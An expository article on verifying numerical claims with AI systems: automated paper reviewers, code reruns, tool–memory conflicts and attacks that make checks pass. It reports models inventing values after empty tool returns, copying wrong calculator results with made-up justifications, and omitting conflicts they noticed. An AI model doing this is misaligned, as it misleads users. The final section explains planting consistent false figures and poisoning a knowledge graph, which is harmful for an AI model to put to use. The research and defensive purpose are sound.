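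## Checking the figures in papers, reports and code repositories

A system that reviews a whole document has to find the claims itself, whereas a check on one growth rate starts with a claim that somebody has already picked out. One paper on generating 3D city scenes contained 116 claims. The system also needs inputs for each claim, which may be in the document, elsewhere on the web, or available only after somebody has run the author's code.

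### Totals, ratios and repeated values

The easiest figures to check are those that follow from other figures in the same document. A column total should equal the sum of its entries, and a value in the abstract should match the one in the body. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe a module of Skepthical, their automated reviewer of scientific papers, that checks such figures. The module covers eleven kinds of relation, including totals, ratios, differences, rounded values and percentages that should add up to 100.

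| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Two models from different companies list numerical statements separately | A slip by one model goes unnoticed |
| Each model quotes at least eight consecutive words around the number, and the number as printed | A model tests a number that isn't in the paper |
| A program keeps only statements where the quotation, the number and the kind of relation all match | The models mean different figures, or one has invented a figure |
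| A third model sees the quotation but not the extracted number, and reads the number again | Both models misread the number in the same way |
| Fixed Python functions do the arithmetic | A model miscalculates or writes a faulty program |

Requiring the models to agree reduces coverage. If each model independently lists 80% of the statements worth testing, the program keeps only 64% of them. Both models can also choose the same wrong relation, for example by mistaking a subtotal for a total. No later step tests that choice, so Python will run the wrong calculation, even if its arithmetic is correct.

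The sales page's "24% a year" would get no Python check, because compound growth isn't one of the eleven relations. A developer who wants growth rates checked would have to add a function for them. After the Python checks, GPT-5.5 reads the full paper once to look for remaining problems, and the report marks whatever the model finds as not mechanically verified.

### How many errors the module caught

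To test Skepthical and eleven other reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues inserted errors into 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Each half received 45 numerical errors. One paper originally reported that a 200-fold speedup cut a 13-hour computation to 4 minutes. The altered version gave 6 minutes, but dividing 13 hours by 200 gives 3.9. Another altered paper described 40% of the cases as inadmissible and "the remaining 75%" as acceptable.

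The table shows the share of numerical errors that some of the reviewers caught. False flags are the share of all objections to the unaltered papers, numerical or not, that the study's assessors judged clearly wrong.

| Reviewer | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 91.1% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
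| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 91.1% | 86.7% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 42.2% | 42.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.5, one call, detailed instructions | 79.5% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one call, short instructions | 88.9% | 95.6% | 17.1% | 21.4% |

Skepthical was no better at finding numerical errors than a single call to GPT-5.5 with the same detailed instructions. It was also the most expensive, at $2.41 per paper, and took about 24 minutes on each. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run its own scripts, cost about $1.73 with detailed instructions, and a single model call cost about $0.55.

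Skepthical's reviews of the astrophysics papers identified 36 of the 45 numerical errors, and the module's own reports contained 27 of those. The module missed the others because no model had selected the statements containing them for checking. Its advantage over a single model call is that it leaves calculations anyone can inspect and rerun.

When asked only for a referee report, Claude Code wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions it wrote 21, and its detection rate more than doubled. Most of that gain came from telling the model what to look for, since the same Claude model with the same instructions but no tools caught 79.1%. Running code added the remaining 12 percentage points. In astrophysics, the numerical errors that Claude Code missed were almost uncorrelated with those that Skepthical missed (the correlation was about 0.04), so together they would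 have caught about 98%.

In the decision rule for checks, f is the chance that a check rejects a true claim. We can't calculate f from Skepthical's false flags alone, because they show only what share of its objections were wrong. About three of its 106 objections to the astrophysics papers were clearly false. If it had tested several hundred correct statements, f would be below 1%, but the study doesn't report how many it tested or give a separate rate for numerical objections.

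### Running a paper's own code

Checking whether a method reached its reported accuracy requires rerunning the experiment, not just recalculating totals. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to do this after two stages that use fewer resources.

The first layer uses only the paper. A language model lists every explicit claim that somebody could verify separately, and splits any claim whose parts could receive different verdicts. The software confirms that each claim's source passage appears in the paper. This layer also checks for unclear figures and for references that match no known publication.

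In the second layer, four agents each handle one kind of evidence. One searches for earlier work that undermines a claim of novelty, one redoes derivations, one compares the described method with the code, and one examines whether the experiments justify the conclusions. When checking a claim requires running code, the last agent writes a plan with the candidate commands and the value the paper reports.

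The third layer carries out the plan in a sandbox. If the code fails, an agent can repair it up to three times, but only by changing things such as file paths and package versions. The experiment itself has to stay the same. Even a successful run counts as evidence only if

(d_o, m_o, θ_o) = (d_c, m_c, θ_c)

where d is the dataset and the part of it used, m is the metric, θ is the model under test, o marks the run and c the claim. Without this condition, the system might reject a correct accuracy figure because it had tested the model on different data.

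FactReview then gives each claim one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is sufficient to support the claim |
| Flawed | There is an error that no reasonable explanation would remove |
| Questioned | There is a specific doubt that the authors might resolve, or the evidence is evenly balanced |
| Unverified | There is too little evidence for any of the other verdicts |

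The "24% a year" on the sales page would be labelled Questioned, because the company might explain that 4.0 was a misprint. The sales figures themselves would stay Unverified until somebody found the annual report.

A language model judges each piece of evidence, and a program assigns the verdict. In the standard setting, the program can label a claim Supported only if at least two thirds of the applicable checks return sufficient support and no contradiction remains unresolved. When Yue and colleagues let a language model apply the same written rules to the same evidence, it labelled 12.4% of faulty claims Supported, compared with 6.8% for the program. Developers should therefore put such rules into code.

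The main test covered 300 papers. Human annotators had rated 4,033 of the claims as Supported, 3,050 as Flawed or Questioned, and the rest as Unverified. In the table, "sound" means Supported and "faulty" means Flawed or Questioned.

| System | Faulty claims labelled Supported | Faulty claims detected | Sound claims labelled Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
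| Claude Code | 16.8% | 68.9% | 80.4% |
| One model call | 29.6% | 43.7% | 76.8% |

FactReview approved less than half as many faulty claims as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had the same instructions and budget. Part of the lead may come from the test's design, because the annotators started from lists of claims that FactReview's software had extracted.

Yue and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, but their other figures set an upper limit on it. FactReview withheld the Supported label from 22.4% of the sound claims. When the researchers required only one check to be sufficient, instead of two thirds of them, 7.1% of the sound claims became Supported, so these must have been Unverified before. That leaves at most 15.3% of the sound claims that FactReview could have wrongly rated Flawed or Questioned.

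FactReview cost $3.20 per paper in model calls, and $14.40 for papers where at least one experiment ran to the end. In a separate study with ten graduate students, reviewers who had its report found 9.4 problems per paper in 25 minutes, while reviewers without help found 5.6 in 96 minutes. The 25 minutes don't include the time FactReview took to write the report.

### Why so few experiments could be rerun

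Only 28 of the 300 papers came with a code repository. For 19 of these, FactReview could get the necessary files and set up the environment. At least one experiment finished for 14, the system recovered the right metric for 11, and the result matched the conditions of a claim for eight. Most of FactReview's performance therefore comes from reading. Without the third layer, it would have approved 8.0% of the faulty claims in the 28 papers instead of 6.5%, a difference of about eight claims out of 510. Dropping the literature search reduced the share of faulty claims it detected across all 300 papers by 14.6 percentage points.

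Successful runs, though, could expose problems that were hard to see in the text. According to the paper on 3D city scenes, users could control the result with written instructions. FactReview ran the program on the same scene with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the image renderer received identical descriptions. A single model call given only the paper and the code's documentation had labelled the claim Supported.

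Another test of the same code measured how far the generated images were from real ones, with lower scores being better. The paper's value was 368.72, but two runs gave 392.46 and 390.18. FactReview rated the claim Questioned, which seems right because an undocumented setting could explain the gap.

Research by AI agents should be easier to rerun, because all the work happens on a computer. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what 24 research agents make public. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a particular run. A seed fixes the program's random choices, so without it, a reviewer who gets a slightly different number can't easily tell a false claim from ordinary variation.

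Nine of the systems used their own results to choose the next step without a human. Only one of the nine had an outside test of the results within that loop, and that system predates agents built on language models. The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues describe their rates as indications of a direction. Still, the rates suggest that a repository link is weak evidence that anyone can confirm the results.

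### Claims about a code repository

A coding agent describing its repository already has most of the inputs it needs to check what it says. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined how often such descriptions are wrong. Claude models had written a 21,000-line program for one user, who gave 678 instructions and wrote none of the code. Leith used language models to split Claude's replies into statements, sort them by kind and score about 3,900 of them.

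| Kind of claim | How to settle it | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact, such as the number of tests that passed | Execute, search or read the code as it was at the time | 5.7% |
| Explanation of how existing code works | The same | 8.9% |
| Diagnosis of a fault | See whether a fix aimed at that cause removed the fault | 10.7% |
| Proposed fix | See whether the change worked and stayed in the code | 6.6% |

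The last rate excludes 107 proposals that the user didn't adopt, because declining a proposal doesn't make it wrong. Counting them as errors would raise the rate to 20.6%. Leith doesn't break the rates down by whether executing, searching or reading settled each claim.

A script first gathered evidence for each statement by rerunning code, searching files and tracing earlier versions. Claude then scored the statement and could collect more evidence until it found nothing new. About 60% of the statements needed no extra round of evidence. Claude was judging statements by Claude, which could bias the verdicts, but OpenAI's Codex found error rates within two percentage points of Claude's. A person rechecked 400 verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category.

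One false statement was that four functions were "called millions of times". Claude had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier, and the highest count was 296,681. Comparing the statement with that tool output, which was already in the conversation, would have caught the error without any new computation.

Error rates per statement understate how often a reply contains an error. Without the proposed fixes, 23% of the replies contained at least one false statement. If 5.7% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, a reply with four or five statements has about a 23% chance of containing an error. Long reports with dozens of figures should be more likely to contain one.

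Leith also looked at 105 occasions when Claude wrote code and then tested it. On 15 of them, a test failed because of a real mistake. In 11 of those 15 cases, the test needed correcting. Claude had written a faulty test in eight, and in three it had changed the program correctly but not updated an older test. The program was wrong in the other four. All of these results come from a single project, and the rates may differ for other programs and users.

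### Figures whose inputs are elsewhere

In news and politics, a claim often comes without the figures needed to check it. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) presents QuanTemp++, a collection of about 15,500 numerical claims that fact-checking websites had already examined. One claim was that India's prime minister had broken election rules by speaking at a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The rules ban campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, and Howrah voted on 10 April, so he hadn't broken them. Checking this takes one subtraction, but the claim includes neither the date of the vote nor the 48-hour limit.

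This example suggests that such systems have more trouble finding the inputs than calculating with them. The paper's results allow a rough test of this. V and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to label claims as true, false or conflicting, and varied the evidence it received.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 50.7 |
| Search results | 65.3% | 59.1 |
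| The fact-checkers' own explanation | 69.7% | 62.9 |

Macro-F1 gives the three labels equal weight. It is more informative than accuracy here, because a program that always answers "false" would be right 57% of the time.

The models often failed even with good evidence, so these results don't support the simple idea that missing inputs are the main obstacle. RoBERTa still got three claims in ten wrong when given the fact-checkers' explanations, which contain both the relevant facts and the reasoning. Moving from search results to explanations improved macro-F1 by less than four points, about half the improvement from moving from no evidence to search results. GPT-3.5, an older chat model, gained more from the explanations, with accuracy rising from 54.2% to 62.3%.

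They don't refute it either. Neither model ran any code, so the test can't separate arithmetic errors from reading errors. The search results were also better than a real system would likely get, because a language model wrote the queries after reading the fact-checkers' finished article, which wouldn't exist for a new claim. A cleaner test would give a current model a code interpreter, supply the right inputs for half of the claims and make it search for the inputs for the rest.

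The other systems better support a broader version of the idea. With both Skepthical and FactReview, the difficulty came before the comparison of numbers. Skepthical's numerical module missed errors because nobody had selected the statements containing them for checking, and FactReview got no result it could compare with a claim for 20 of the 28 papers with code.

The results table for QuanTemp++ contains a mistake that a reader can find with simple arithmetic. For the program that always answers "false", the F1 scores for the three labels are 0, 72.64 and 0, so the macro-F1, which is their plain average, is 24.21. The table lists 24.21 as the weighted average and 41.42 as the macro-F1, evidently by swapping the two values. The averages in the table above are consistent with the scores for the separate labels.

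### What "unverified" tells a reader

A claim can be labelled Unverified for reasons that have little to do with its truth. The authors may not have released their data, the code may need a package that no longer exists, or FactReview may have reached its limit of 60 minutes and 10 million tokens. The verdict also depends on who is checking. In a study of 36 papers, human reviewers labelled 53.6% of the claims they found as Unverified, and FactReview gave the same label to only 31.2% of those.

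FactReview's results make it possible to estimate what the verdict is worth as evidence. Of the 3,050 faulty claims, the system detected 2,330 and approved 207, which leaves 513, or 16.8%, as Unverified. For sound claims, the share was between 7.1% and 22.4%. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the verdict = odds before × P(verdict | faulty) / P(verdict | sound)

If 5% of the claims in a collection are faulty and FactReview performs as it did in the test, its verdicts change the chance that a given claim is faulty as follows.

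| Verdict | Chance that the claim is faulty |
|---|---|
| Supported | About 0.5% |
| Unverified | 4% to 11% |
| Flawed or Questioned | At least 21% |

An Unverified claim is about as doubtful as it was before the check, or somewhat more so. The calculation also counts as Unverified any claims that FactReview never extracted, because the study scored them that way. A reader shouldn't conclude that an Unverified claim is false or treat it as having passed.

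Published error rates often exclude statements that the scorers could not reproduce. Leith's 5.7% error rate excludes them, so the true rate would be higher if those statements were wrong more often than the others.

A system that treats Unverified as a pass also rewards authors for withholding their code and data, and anyone who plants a false figure can get it passed the same way. Treating it as a failure would reject many honest papers, including most of the 272 in the test that had no code repository. Showing the reason next to the verdict is better, as FactReview does when it names the missing materials. A reader who sees "the starting sales figure has no source" can look for the annual report, and one who sees "the time limit was reached" can run the check again.

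## What to believe when the result and the text disagree

For the sales page, the program outputs 14.0% a year and the page gives 24%. The model may also produce a third value from its training, and any of the three can be wrong.

### Why no source can always win

These invented variations of the sales example show where fixed rules, such as always trusting the interpreter's output, fail.

| What went wrong | Page | Program | Model's own answer | Correct rate |
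|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page's author miscalculated | 24% | 14.0% | 14% | 14.0% |
| The program counts three years instead of two | 14% | 9.1% | 14% | 14.0% |
| The model remembers an older growth rate | 14% | 14.0% | 20% | 14.0% |
| A widely copied misprint turned 3.4 million into 4.0 | 24% | 14.0% | 14% | 23.7% |

A rule that always picks one source fails whenever that source is wrong and another is right. The page is wrong in the first row, the program in the second and the model's own answer in the third. A majority vote gives the right answer in those three rows but fails in the last, because the program and the model both rely on the misprint.

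A rule that sometimes fails could still be good enough if it failed rarely. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) provides figures to test this. The researchers had seven models answer questions once from memory alone and once with tools alone, and they call a difference between the two answers a tool–memory conflict. The last three columns below are calculated from their counts.

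| Model | Questions with a conflict | Tool right | Own answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9% | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 7% | 44% | 48% |

Always believing the tool is the better fixed rule for GPT-4o, but it gives the right answer in only half of the conflicts. For Qwen-2.5, always believing memory is better. The models operated the tools themselves, so a "wrong tool" often means a tool that the model used badly, which probably explains much of QwQ's result. (The paper puts the average conflict rate at 49.8%, but its figures for the seven models average 39.9%.)

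### Six steps after a disagreement

Instead of picking a winner in advance, a system can look for the fault, starting with the cheapest test.

| Step | Faults it can expose | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the code ran | Crashes, empty or unreadable output | A program that runs but calculates the wrong thing |
| Compare the result with a rough estimate | A wrong sign, a misplaced decimal point | Small errors, or a correct number for the wrong company |
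| Rerun the code | A one-off fault | Any fault that persists |
| Use a second method | A mistake in the first formula | Wrong inputs or a misreading that both methods share |
| Recheck the inputs | Copying errors, wrong years or units | Figures that are false in the original source |
| Answer and report the disagreement | None, but the reader can look for what the system missed | – |

A model should check that the code's output contains a usable value, because a success message is not enough. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values such as account balances with tools that never returned a usable one. When the tool return had the status "error", the model always reported the failure honestly. When the status was "ok" but the return held a placeholder in place of the value, 45.3% of the model's responses were dishonest.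 In those, it invented a value, repeated the placeholder as the answer, or gave a false reason for not answering.

Developers can have the software around the interpreter turn an empty result or a missing number into an explicit error before the model sees it. Sethi and colleagues recommend this change but have not tested it. A usable number may still be wrong. In more than a third of the wrong competition answers that Bai and colleagues collected, all the code had run without errors.

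**A rough estimate provides a check on the result.** In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues point out that people use tools with some expectation of the result. Someone multiplying 120 by 131, for example, expects a number above 10,000 that ends in zero. On the sales page, total growth is 5.2 / 4.0 − 1 = 30% over two years, and compounding brings the yearly rate slightly below half of that. This estimate supports the program's 14.0% over the page's 24%, but it probably wouldn't rule out 15.0%, the result of dividing 30% by two.

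An estimate also can't show whom a number belongs to. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, give the example of a tool that returns the correct top revenue, $450,000, with the name of the wrong store. Checking the amount won't catch this error, so the model has to go back to the row in the table. *RITE* (2026), a set of tests for shopping agents, reports that silent errors do the most damage when they occur in categories, which a rough estimate can't check.

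Rerunning the code can correct an answer based on a false result. Tao and Yin tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 data analysis tasks. Their software falsified one tool return per task and left the source tables intact. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of the tasks. When the system started over without showing the model its first answer and used the second answer, success rose to 100%. The average time rose from 17 to 36 seconds.

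The second attempt succeeded because the fault had gone away. In a controlled version with 24 tasks, fresh attempts got 48 out of 48 answers right when the tool's second result was correct, and 0 out of 48 when it contained the same falsehood. Similarly, a growth program with a wrong formula or wrong inputs will print the same wrong number every time it runs. Getting 14.0% again therefore rules out little more than a temporary fault in the interpreter.

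Checking with a second method helps only as far as it avoids what may have gone wrong in the first. In some of Tao and Yin's tests, later tool returns could also be false. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the model carried out a new check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned corrupted evidence. If the interpreter may be faulty, the second method should avoid it. Here the model can multiply in words: 1.14² is about 1.30, and 4.0 × 1.30 = 5.2, the correct value.

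Both methods start from 4.0 and 5.2, so the model still has to check these figures against the company's annual report. This step comes late because it requires another search, but it often resolves the disagreement when the claim is derived from other figures. If a system can take only one more step after a calculation that ran without errors, it should usually check the inputs rather than rerun the calculation.

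If the system finds a fault at any step, it should fix the fault and compare the two figures again, because a page can contain both a misprint and a miscalculation. If it finds no fault, the disagreement remains unresolved, and the answer has to include both figures.

### Too much trust: the broken calculator

A model may never start these steps if it accepts the result as correct. Sun and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a calculator that was always wrong. They generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), with numbers of up to three or four digits in the hardest group. The calculator's answer had one wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. When five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were given each equation with its wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with their best results without a calculator. The models often copied the wrong number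 and produced made-up justifications for it.

Most models did better when a short disclaimer warned them that the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. GPT-4's rose from 86% to 89%.

When the researchers added 300 correct calculator answers and asked the models only to accept or reject each one, the disclaimer led the smaller models to reject far too many correct answers. Reasoning step by step sometimes made this worse, because models miscopied the equation, got a different result and rejected the calculator's answer. A system that compares the model's own calculation with a tool's result should therefore first confirm that both used the same numbers.

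Models rejected wrong answers more often when more characters differed from the correct answer, while the numerical size of the error mattered less. The rejection rate dropped sharply for answers above one million. Working out an estimate is therefore a better check than judging whether a number looks odd.

These models are old, but in the overreliance study, current ones still adopted wrong results from a code executor in roughly a third of cases. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested a more realistic situation, in which one tool call goes wrong partway through a longer task such as booking a trip. Six models worked on 24 tasks, and another model judged from their next message whether they had treated the tool's output as a problem.

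| What the tool returned | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 26.8% |

Models objected to more than a quarter of the correct returns (last row), so some of the 58.8% in the row above may be objections they would have raised anyway. The errors were also fairly large, with numbers off by 20% to 60%. The page's 24% is about 70% above the correct 14.0%, while the mistaken 15.0% is only 7% above it and would presumably be harder to notice.

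Kraishan also added a line to the prompts of two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with this line and 60.6% without it. The disclaimer in the calculator experiment had worked much better, perhaps because those models had only one number to judge, while Kraishan's models also had to carry out a plan. If that explanation is right, a system should ask about a suspicious result in a separate request.

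Choosing a model that reasons at length before answering doesn't solve the problem either. Reasoning models detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their next action more often, but reached the intended end state no more often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, and in one pair the reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so the results may not hold for other models.

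### Too little trust: ignoring correct code

Some models make the opposite mistake and trust their own reasoning over a correct program result. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to solve mathematical problems with a mixture of reasoning and Python code. One problem asked for the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model's reasoning led to 18, its program returned 17, and it answered 18. It could have caught the error by substituting x = 4 into the equation, which gives y = −1 and a squared distance of 16 + 1 = 17.

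The researchers call ignoring a correct result "Tool Ignored". It made up at least 15% of the wrong answers for every combination of model and problem set they examined. That share can't be compared directly with an adoption rate, because it leaves out the questions that the models got right. For a model that gets 40% of its answers wrong, it would amount to at least 6% of all questions.

Their remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, uses the model's confidence in the code that it has just written. At each of the n tokens in the program, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method takes the highest probability at each position, p₁ to pₙ, and combines them as a geometric mean:

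C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

The software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning. If C is at least 0.96, the sentence is an instruction to believe the result. Otherwise, it is an instruction to reconsider the code or the reasoning. This requires no training, but the software needs access to the token probabilities.

Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models, with ReTool-32B gaining the most, from 61.7% to 69.2%. These averages weight each set equally, regardless of size. ReTool-32B improved by 13.4 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by 2.8 points on a set of 500. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the models accepted every result, or so high that they accepted none.

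The formula can miss a single doubtful token in a long program. Suppose a model writes a 20-token program and assigns 99% probability to every token except one, perhaps the exponent in the growth formula, to which it assigns only 50%. C is then 0.957, and the model has to reconsider. In a 60-token program with the same doubtful exponent, C rises to 0.979, and the model is told to believe the result. Checking the lowest single probability as well would catch this case, but it would also raise more false alarms.

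Confidence in the code also doesn't measure whether the inputs are correct. A model can copy a misprinted 4.0 into its program with complete certainty, and the score will be high. The score also won't fall if the interpreter corrupts the output. The method is therefore best suited to problems with given numbers and a working interpreter, which is how Xu and colleagues tested it. For retrieved claims, a high score is a reason to check the inputs next.

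### Four cases of source correctness

A test that measures only how often a model accepts wrong tool results can reward it for rejecting correct ones. A model that ignored every tool would get a perfect score. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking separately whether the tool is correct and whether the model's own answer is correct. This gives four cases, each with its own target.

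| | Tool return correct | Tool return wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Own answer correct** | Give the answer they share | Keep the own answer |
| **Own answer wrong** | Follow the tool | Reject both, report the conflict and don't answer |

The benchmark has 542 factual questions with short answers, such as names, places and dates. Each model first gave its best guess without a tool, then got the same question with a tool return that the researchers had made correct or wrong. A wrong return was a plausible answer of the same type, such as another person from a similar period. Because the researchers controlled the returns, they knew the right response to every question in advance, which they couldn't have known by observing natural disagreements.

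Varlamov and colleagues then tried to improve four models by fine-tuning them on examples of the right choice. Half of the training examples had a correct tool return and half a wrong one, so the models couldn't succeed by always trusting or always rejecting the tool. Each cell below shows the rate before this training, followed by the rate after it.

| Model | Keeps its correct answer against a wrong tool | Follows a correct tool when its own answer is wrong | Repeats the tool when both are wrong | Declines to answer after a tool error |
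|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% → 31.6% | 93.1% → 92.8% | 78.6% → 78.6% | 84.4% → 70.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% → 26.9% | 86.3% → 91.8% | 79.4% → 83.6% | 99.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% → 3.3% | 91.8% → 97.7% | 86.0% → 92.0% | 80.6% → 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% → 53.4% | 86.0% → 57.9% | 78.4% → 37.6% | 73.9% → 16.2% |

Before training, when the models had a correct answer and the tool returned a wrong one, they kept the correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. They followed the tool at similar rates whether it was right or both sources were wrong, so they were mostly applying a fixed rule of believing the tool.

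Training helped Gemma and Llama tell the two situations apart. They kept more of their correct answers, and followed correct tools about as often as before or more often. Mistral improved most at keeping correct answers but mainly became more suspicious, because it also stopped following many correct tools. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the tool is at fault. Let a be the share of conflicts in which the model is right and the tool wrong, and suppose the reverse holds in all the others. Training pays off for Mistral if

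0.534·a + 0.579·(1 − a) > 0.109·a + 0.860·(1 − a)

which means a > 0.40. (The calculation is approximate, because the rates before and after training cover slightly different questions.) Few interpreters are wrong in 40% of the disagreements, but a search tool on a heavily poisoned topic might be.

Prompts produced similar trade-offs. When Llama was warned that the tool might be unreliable, it kept its correct answers 13 percentage points more often, but it followed correct tool returns 7 points less often and was 61 points less likely to decline after a tool error. An instruction to abstain and report any disagreement did more harm, cutting the rate at which Llama followed correct returns from 88% to 24%.

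These models all have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a single test, a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama kept 21% of its correct answers, so size alone may not help much. The more important limit is that the questions are factual lookups. A model can recompute a growth rate it doubts, but it can do little to check a birthplace it remembers beyond weighing its memory against the tool's answer. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for calculations. MemToC also doesn't test conflicts between a retrieved page and a program's output, which is the kind of conflict that checking the sales page produces.

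### Reporting the disagreement

Models seldom tell the user about a disagreement on their own. Two annotators read 120 MemToC responses to wrong tool returns and found none that mentioned one. The models that Yang and colleagues tested warned the user in 4.2% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an especially clear case. When it adopted a false search result, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers contained a warning.

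People seem to want to be told when sources disagree. In 100 conflict scenarios, the MemToC annotators generally preferred a response that stated the disagreement to one that chose a source without mentioning it. When both sources were wrong, they preferred an admission of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal. The annotators also wrote the paper, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users.

Sethi and colleagues found that a fixed format helps a model report a failed retrieval. They instructed the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and explained when to choose FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Instructing the model to verify the tool return, without a label for failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Software can read the label and treat a missing one as a warning, since nearly half of the responses that omitted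 it contained a fabricated value.

Every tool call in that experiment failed, so the result doesn't show how often a model would write FAILED above a good value. Nobody has tested such a label for disagreements between a page and a calculation, but it would be easy to try, with options such as "agree", "disagree" and "not compared". The software can fill in the label itself, because it has both the page's 24% and the interpreter's 14.0%, and comparing them takes no judgement.

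The model should word its answer according to what it could confirm. If the annual report confirms both sales figures, the answer can be "Sales grew by 14.0% a year; the page's figure of 24% doesn't match its own sales figures." If the model can't find the report, it should write that the page gives 24% but its sales figures imply 14.0%, and that it couldn't confirm which is right.

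## How a check can pass while the claim is false

When a program and a page disagree, a well-built system starts looking for the fault. When they agree, it usually stops, so an error behind a pass can reach the user unnoticed. A pass counts as evidence only if the check would probably have failed had the claim been false. In the decision rule for checks, d is the chance that a check catches a false claim and f the chance that it rejects a true one. Bayes' rule then gives

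odds of a false claim after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a check rejects 90% of the false claims and 3% of the true ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a claim is false to about 0.5%. If the check rejects none of the false claims, the chance stays at about 5%, although the pass seems to give the user a reason to trust the claim more. Corrupted tool output can cause a false pass, but a false pass can also happen when the interpreter runs the code correctly.

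### False inputs

The sales page was easy to refute because it contained a false growth rate next to true sales figures. Suppose somebody plants a version with final sales of 6.15 million instead of 5.2. Then

(6.15 / 4.0)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 0.240

and the check passes, although the company really grew by 14.0% a year. Allowing for rounding, the page's figures fit any rate from 23.2% to 24.8%.

An attacker can find such an input with one line of algebra. To support a growth rate g over t years from a starting figure S, the attacker gives the final figure as S·(1 + g)^t. Replacing one input with a trustworthy value doesn't prevent this while the attacker can choose another. If the system takes the 5.2 million from the company's annual report, the attacker can give a starting figure of 3.4 million. If the system takes both sales figures from the report, the attacker can claim that the rise took fifteen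 months instead of two years. The possible rates then run from 21.2% to 25.6%, a range that again includes 24%.

An attacker who doesn't know about the check may accidentally leave a contradiction on the page, but one who knows about it will remove the contradiction by changing a number. For planted pages, d then drops towards zero, however well it was measured on honest mistakes. Every input, including the dates, therefore needs a source that the attacker can't edit. The system should reach that source through an address it already has, such as that of a regulator's register of company reports, because a link on the planted page may lead to a forged report.

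*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily models accept false inputs and then reason from them correctly. The attack targeted a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. AI agents queried this graph of about 42 million nodes to answer questions about a large body of software. In the main scenario, the agent had to decide whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in text a user enters. Before the attack, the agent found no functions that receive a user's request, clean it and pass it to a database, and it answered that it couldn't confirm any protection. The attacker then added three nodes for such functions, although the cleaning function did not exist in the real code. From the altered graph, the agent could reasonably conclude that the software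 was protected.

Researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each, with a tool that returned the false entries. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. These include six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the raters had first classified as mixed; without them, that model's acceptance rate would be 80% instead of 100%. The question's yes-or-no wording also contributed. When the researchers instead asked three of the models for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3%, 6.9% and 55.2%. The models hedged more in response to the open question, but that doesn't mean they had recognised the forgery.

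Models accepted convincing forgeries far more often than crude ones. All three models tested on this rejected a function called hack_sanitize_v2. They accepted 15% to 32% of entries that had ordinary names but a suspicious detail, such as the wrong file extension, and 100% of entries that followed the naming conventions and cited a known security standard. A sales figure is easier to forge than any of these, because a number has no name or file extension that could look suspicious.

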